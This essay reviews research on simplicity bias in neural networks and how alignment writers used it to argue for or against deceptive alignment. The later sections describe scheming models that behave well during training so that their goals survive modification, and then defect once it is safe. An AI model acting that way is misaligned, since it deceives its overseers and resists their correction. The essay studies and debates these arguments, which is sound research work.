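Networks might favour low-frequency functions even without training. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues object that earlier work on spectral bias and simplicity bias mixes up the effects of the architecture with those of gradient descent. To isolate the architecture, they drew weights at random, evaluated each network on a grid of inputs and calculated the average frequency of the resulting function. They also measured how well the function compresses, and the two measures were closely correlated.

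ReLU networks gave low-frequency functions at every depth and weight scale tested. With tanh or sine units, the frequency rose steeply with depth and weight scale, which fits what Mingard and colleagues found for tanh networks with large weights. Two common components, layer normalization (which rescales the signals inside each layer) and residual connections (which let signals skip past a layer), reduced or removed this increase. The team also built a network out of sine waves that favoured no frequency. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice. They conclude that simplicity bias is a property of certain popular components, not of neural networks in general.

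Spectral bias is a claim about what happens over time during training. These measurements involve no training, so they aren't automatically evidence for or against it. For example, a tanh network with large weights starts from a fast-varying function, but we can't infer from this which part of a target it will fit first.

Teney and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that the different senses are related. They trained two-layer networks on images of digits next to a band of colour, where both the digit and the colour predicted the target. They put a multiplier in front of each activation function to adjust how complex the network's functions were at random weights. With a low setting, the trained networks relied on the colour. They recognized the digit best at an intermediate setting and did worse at higher ones. The complexity of an architecture's functions at random weights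 can therefore affect which feature it learns, at least in small networks on one artificial task.

### One name, several measurements

Recent papers often treat such links as settled. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), in reviewing earlier work, attributes the preference for simple features during training to the large share of parameter space that features of low Kolmogorov complexity occupy. On this account, simplicity bias in Valle Pérez's sense causes simplicity bias in Shah's. The coloured-digit experiment gives this explanation some support, but Shah measured the simplicity of features by counting linear pieces, which is not a measure of Kolmogorov complexity.

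In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) define simplicity bias as a tendency to represent simple functions, citing both Valle Pérez and Shah, but they measure it by comparing a model's sensitivity to low and high image frequencies. They study CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They gradually replace either the low or the high frequencies of one picture with those of another and record how much the model's output changes. Their score is the ratio of the low-frequency change to the high-frequency change. In one model, smoother activation functions raised the score from 1.59 to 2.42, while an older measure based on blending whole images stayed at 0.31 or 0.32.

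The new score picks up differences that the older one misses, but it uses image frequency, which Xu and colleagues had explicitly set aside. It shows which parts of an image affect the output, so it is closer to measuring a preference for certain features than to measuring the simplicity of the whole function. A model could respond only to the blurred outlines in a picture and still respond to them in a very complicated way.

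The practical conclusions depend on how simplicity bias is measured. Shah and colleagues suggested that it makes networks fail when conditions change, hypothesizing that misleading features tend to be simple. Chang and colleagues found that models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on images from changed conditions. The two views need not conflict, because relying on a single easy feature and being insensitive to fine detail are different kinds of simplicity bias.

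## How alignment writers took up the phrase

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Writers in this field were using "simplicity bias" by June 2019, when *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) said that almost all training methods would very probably show it. Other machine learning researchers used simplicity to help explain why networks predict well, but alignment writers came to see it as a reason to worry about what kind of program training might produce.

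### From simple functions to programs that search

The 2019 paper is about networks that themselves carry out a search. A chess program searches when it considers many possible moves and picks the one that scores best by some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call any system that works this way an optimizer, and a trained network that does so a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer's internal goal may differ from the goal of training. For example, suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks red things does as well there as one that seeks doors, and the two behave differently only when the doors are blue.

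Whether a system is an optimizer depends on what happens inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does no searching.

Simplicity bias is one of the paper's reasons for expecting training to produce mesa-optimizers. It lists three sources of the bias:

- A network of limited size has to fit as much good performance as it can into the weights it has.
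- Developers may penalize large weights, or restrict the architecture by making parts of the network share weights.
- The architecture may favour simple functions even without a penalty. The evidence cited for this is the 2018 paper by Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis on random weights.

Two of the paper's five authors, Joar Skalse and Vladimir Mikulik, also co-wrote the 2019 proof that random weights favour lopsided functions.

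The paper then moves from simple functions to compressed policies, meaning short sets of instructions for choosing what to do. Its example is a network that has to output a path through one long maze. Suppose the route passes 10,000 junctions with three options at each. Writing down every turn takes about 16,000 bits. A routine that can solve any maze might take 300 characters of code, or 2,400 bits. If training favours short descriptions, it could therefore produce a general maze-solver from a single maze. With only 100 junctions, the list of turns takes about 160 bits, which is shorter than the routine.

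This is algorithm-level simplicity, meaning how short the code for a network's procedure can be. It differs from the simplicity of a function because several procedures can compute the same function. For example, several procedures can compute the function that outputs 1 when an even number of its seven binary inputs are 1. One reads the inputs in turn and flips its answer whenever it reads a 1. Another adds up the inputs and checks whether the total is 0, 2, 4 or 6. A third looks up the answer in a stored table of 128 entries. All three produce the same string of 128 output bits, so the experiments with random weights would give them the same complexity score, although the table takes far more code.

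The two kinds of simplicity can conflict. A network that has memorized one path and outputs it for every maze computes a constant function, which has the lowest possible frequency and a table of outputs that compresses extremely well. By those standards the memorized path is simpler than the maze-solver, but by length of code it is more complex. The 2018 result therefore can't show on its own that training favours compact procedures.

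Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a method looking for the shortest program would find an optimizer, but "less clear" that realistic training methods would. They also expected a preference for fast computation to make mesa-optimizers less likely, since searching takes time.

They applied the same reasoning to goals. Many different goals produce good behaviour in training, so some of the unintended ones are probably simpler than the intended one. They compared this to evolution, which selects for the spread of genes. To care about that directly, early humans would have needed an inborn model of DNA, which they could not observe. Food and pain are much easier to specify because they relate directly to sensory input.

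### Articles and forums

Chris Mingard, who led the 2020 comparison of SGD with random sampling, explained the research on random weights in two popular articles. In *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, Mingard uses "simplicity bias" to mean that P(f), the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f, is higher for simple functions. According to Mingard, an ideal learner would pick the function of lowest Kolmogorov complexity that fits the training data. *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, the companion article, presents the 2020 comparison.

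Both articles drew discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. One explainer there, *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, defines complexity as the length of a hypothetical program that would compute the same mapping as the network. The network itself need not run anything like that program. The explainer's example of a simple mapping is whether an image has an even number of black pixels.

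In the discussion of that post, Mingard agreed that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure for networks. For example, a program that copies a binary number is about as short as a program can be, but an ordinary fully connected network that learns to copy odd numbers does not reliably copy even ones. Every odd binary number ends in 1, so the training data fit both copying the last digit and always outputting 1 there.

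Some readers found the bias reassuring. *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?* (2022) imagines asking a future version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for a story. Siri could copy one from the internet or kidnap a great author and force them to write one. The post predicts that a network would favour copying because the instructions for it are much shorter, but acknowledges that the words "tell me a story" could lead to either outcome without getting any longer. A commenter added that building a new agent to do a task may be simple even when what that agent will do is complicated to describe.

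By then "simplicity bias" was common in informal discussion on the forum, and writers often did not specify what was supposed to be simple.

### The argument for deceptive alignment

Hubinger drew the opposite lesson from the Siri post in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a talk he posted on LessWrong as evhub. A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training to look aligned, so that it can pursue some other goal later.

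The 2019 paper gives a small example of an agent that makes five runs through a grid. Training can change the agent only after each of the first two runs. It rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. If the agent goes to B on the first run, training replaces its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B on the other three.

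Hubinger compares this kind of model with two aligned kinds, one with the training goal built in and one whose goal is to find out what the training goal is and pursue it. All three perform equally well in training, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias.

The talk treats separately the possibility that the result depends heavily on the route training takes. The simplicity argument is for the other case, in which training ends in much the same place whatever the route. Hubinger leaned slightly towards that case, partly because of the 2020 comparison. The argument has three steps:

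1. Among models that do equally well in training, training favours those whose algorithm takes less code to write down.
2. Each of these models has a world model (its knowledge of how things work), a search procedure and a goal. All of them need about the same knowledge and the same ability to plan, so they differ mainly in how much code their goals take.
3. An aligned model's goal has to spell out what the developers want, or at least point to it reliably, and this may be complicated. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, so its goal can be very short.

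The deceptive model's advantage grows with the complexity of the training goal. Hubinger expresses this advantage in bits and says its size is unclear. Modest changes to training might overcome an advantage of 10 bits, but developers might have to redesign training fundamentally to overcome one of 10,000.

A preference for speed would favour aligned models over deceptive ones, because a deceptive model has to work out each time that playing along serves its real goal. Hubinger doubted that developers could rely on this. In one set of translation experiments, networks just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new data, which he took as a sign that favouring minimal computation makes models generalize badly. His best guess was that training would produce deceptive models by default.

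### Does training favour short code?

Hubinger's evidence for the first step comes from the other senses of simplicity bias. The 2020 comparison concerns which functions networks reach, and the talk's opening illustration, in which an image classifier sorts by colour when it could have sorted by shape, concerns which features they use. Neither measures the length of the code for a network's internal computation. The commenter TurnTrout questioned the illustration, arguing that image networks prefer texture to shape because developers train them on small random crops, which seldom show a whole shape. Hubinger replied that the data and the inductive bias both matter and neither alone determines the result.

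Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, a section of the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, finds discussions of this topic "often problematically vague". Carlsmith calls deceptively aligned models of this kind schemers, and separates three meanings of "simple":

| Meaning | What makes an algorithm or hypothesis simple | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Re-writing simplicity | A short program can express the algorithm | The length depends on the programming language |
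| Parameter simplicity | The network uses few weights to encode the algorithm | It is unclear how to measure this |
| Trivial simplicity | The hypothesis was more probable to begin with | Calling it simple adds nothing |

Hubinger's definition is the first. Carlsmith isn't sure that, when the argument depends on small differences between models, one can safely ignore the constant that a change of language adds. He prefers to think about how many weights an algorithm uses. An algorithm that uses fewer weights leaves more for other tasks, which should improve performance. This is a reason to expect training to favour compact algorithms, and it doesn't depend on the experiments with random weights.

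One explanation for simplicity bias is that training methods work well because they favour simple patterns, and patterns in the world are simple. This would give a reason to expect a network to have simple beliefs, but not simple goals, because on most views there is no true goal in the world for a network's goal to match.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that appeals to simplicity can be trivial. If "simple" means "short in a language that gives likely hypotheses short names", then simple hypotheses are likely by definition, and we can't use our intuitions about which goals are simple to predict what training will produce. They prefer to look at biases that researchers have observed, which they think count against scheming. One is the bias towards low frequencies, since a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to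 subtle signs that it can safely stop behaving well.

As this objection shows, whether a rule counts as simple depends on the measure. A rule such as "behave well until it is safe not to" is simple by length of code because it is short to write, but complex by frequency because its effects are abrupt. However, the experiments on frequency mostly used small networks and inputs such as images or points on a line. Language models already change their answers completely when one word of a question changes, so a bias towards low frequencies does not prevent every sharp switch. It may make such switches harder to learn, but that is a weaker conclusion than Belrose and Pope draw.

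### Do the models differ only in their goals?

RobertKirk, a commenter on the talk, objected to how it compares the complexity of deceptive and aligned models. To behave well in training, a deceptive model needs a full description of the training goal in its world model, along with some way to refer to that description when planning. If an aligned model has the same world model, its own goal can use the same reference, so the deceptive model has little or no advantage in simplicity.

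Hubinger had allowed for goals that refer to the world model, but argued that a reference that is right in every situation takes more code. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a very short rule for finding its mother, but the rule fails if the first thing it sees is a human. RobertKirk's point still applies, though, because a deceptive model also needs a reliable way to identify what training rewards, or it will fail in the same situations.

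An audience member suggested to Hubinger that a deceptive model must be more complex, because it has a representation of the training process as well as its own goal. Hubinger answered that the extra reasoning happens in the activations, the temporary values a network computes each time it runs, and adds nothing to the weights. In his view, a general search procedure that starts from a long-term goal will find that playing along is useful. Carlsmith is less sure, and thinks that reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect could require additional weights.

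Belrose and Pope reject the division into parts. They argue that a separate goal that developers or training could swap for another would be wasteful, because the rest of the network would have to keep information useful for many goals it does not have, and that networks do better when training shapes the whole network for the task. In their view, a model learns many habits suited to particular situations, and "goal" is a label people apply to the resulting behaviour.

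They add that even an explicit internal goal may not control behaviour in the way the argument needs. In their example, a hospital system has a language model propose N plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and picks the one with the lowest risk. Raising N leads to plans that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than to plots against potential plaintiffs. This is a good objection to assuming that any internal score will act as a far-reaching goal, but it doesn't rule out training producing a system that plans more flexibly. Hubinger says in the talk that real models probably won't divide neatly into the three parts, and offers the division as a simplification that makes the analysis possible.

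### How much does a short goal save?

Carlsmith grants that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, and estimates how many weights a simpler goal would save. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights. A schemer whose goal took a single weight would save at most 999,999, or about a millionth of the model.

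Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer needs the concept of honesty anyway in order to appear honest. The only saving is in the number of bits it takes to point to one concept rather than another. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵), each can have its own 50-bit label, so pointing to a concept of average complexity takes at most about 50 bits more than pointing to the simplest. At one weight per bit, that is one part in twenty billion of the model's weights.

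Whether 50 bits is negligible depends on how strictly training favours short code. If every extra bit halved a model's probability, a model 50 bits shorter than its rival would be about 10¹⁵ times as likely. Carlsmith doesn't assume such a strict rule, and the experiments with random weights can't settle the matter because they measured the outputs of small networks, not the goals of large ones. Hubinger also judges each kind of model by its simplest member, which is misleading if the more complex members are together more probable than the simplest one, as complex functions can be in a random network.

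How much complexity this avoids also depends on the training goal. "Act in accordance with human values" may be a much more complicated goal than "get gold coins." Hubinger thought models trained only to predict text were less likely to become deceptive, because prediction is a very simple goal.

Carlsmith points out that if training strongly favours simple goals and the path it takes doesn't affect the result, it should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever the training task. If that goal were "maximize hydrogen", a model trained to collect gold coins would end up with that goal. Carlsmith doubts this would happen. One could reply that goals related to the training task are easier for the model to represent, but that would also be true of the intended goal.

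### Counting functions and counting programs

Belrose and Pope mainly dispute a related argument, that training will probably produce a schemer because far more goals are compatible with scheming than with being aligned. They compare this to the case of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Nearly every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers elsewhere, so by the same reasoning the network should fail on new sums, but in practice networks learn to add. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than guessing on new data, which shows that bad solutions exist, but ordinary training avoids them.

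Defenders of the argument reply that one should count programs, not functions. Suppose that programs are 20,000 bits long and can ignore the bits they do not need. A routine for addition that takes 2,000 bits leaves 18,000 free, so 2¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ programs contain it. A table of the 992 answers takes about 14,200 bits and leaves only 5,800, so at most 2⁵⁸⁰⁰ programs contain any given table. By this count, programs with the addition routine far outnumber those with any given table, and the failed prediction about overfitting no longer discredits the argument about scheming.

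This reply turns the counting argument back into a simplicity argument, because shorter programs leave more bits free. It is also open to the same doubt about whether training behaves like a random choice among programs. SGD adjusts the weights of a network whose size and running time are fixed in advance, and it never compares programs of different lengths. Critics have therefore asked for a version of the argument based on infinitely wide networks, which Mingard's team used in 2020 and which at least approximate the behavior of real networks. Defenders accept that this would be a better basis, but it is hard to draw conclusions about a property as abstract as deception from the statistics of random weights.
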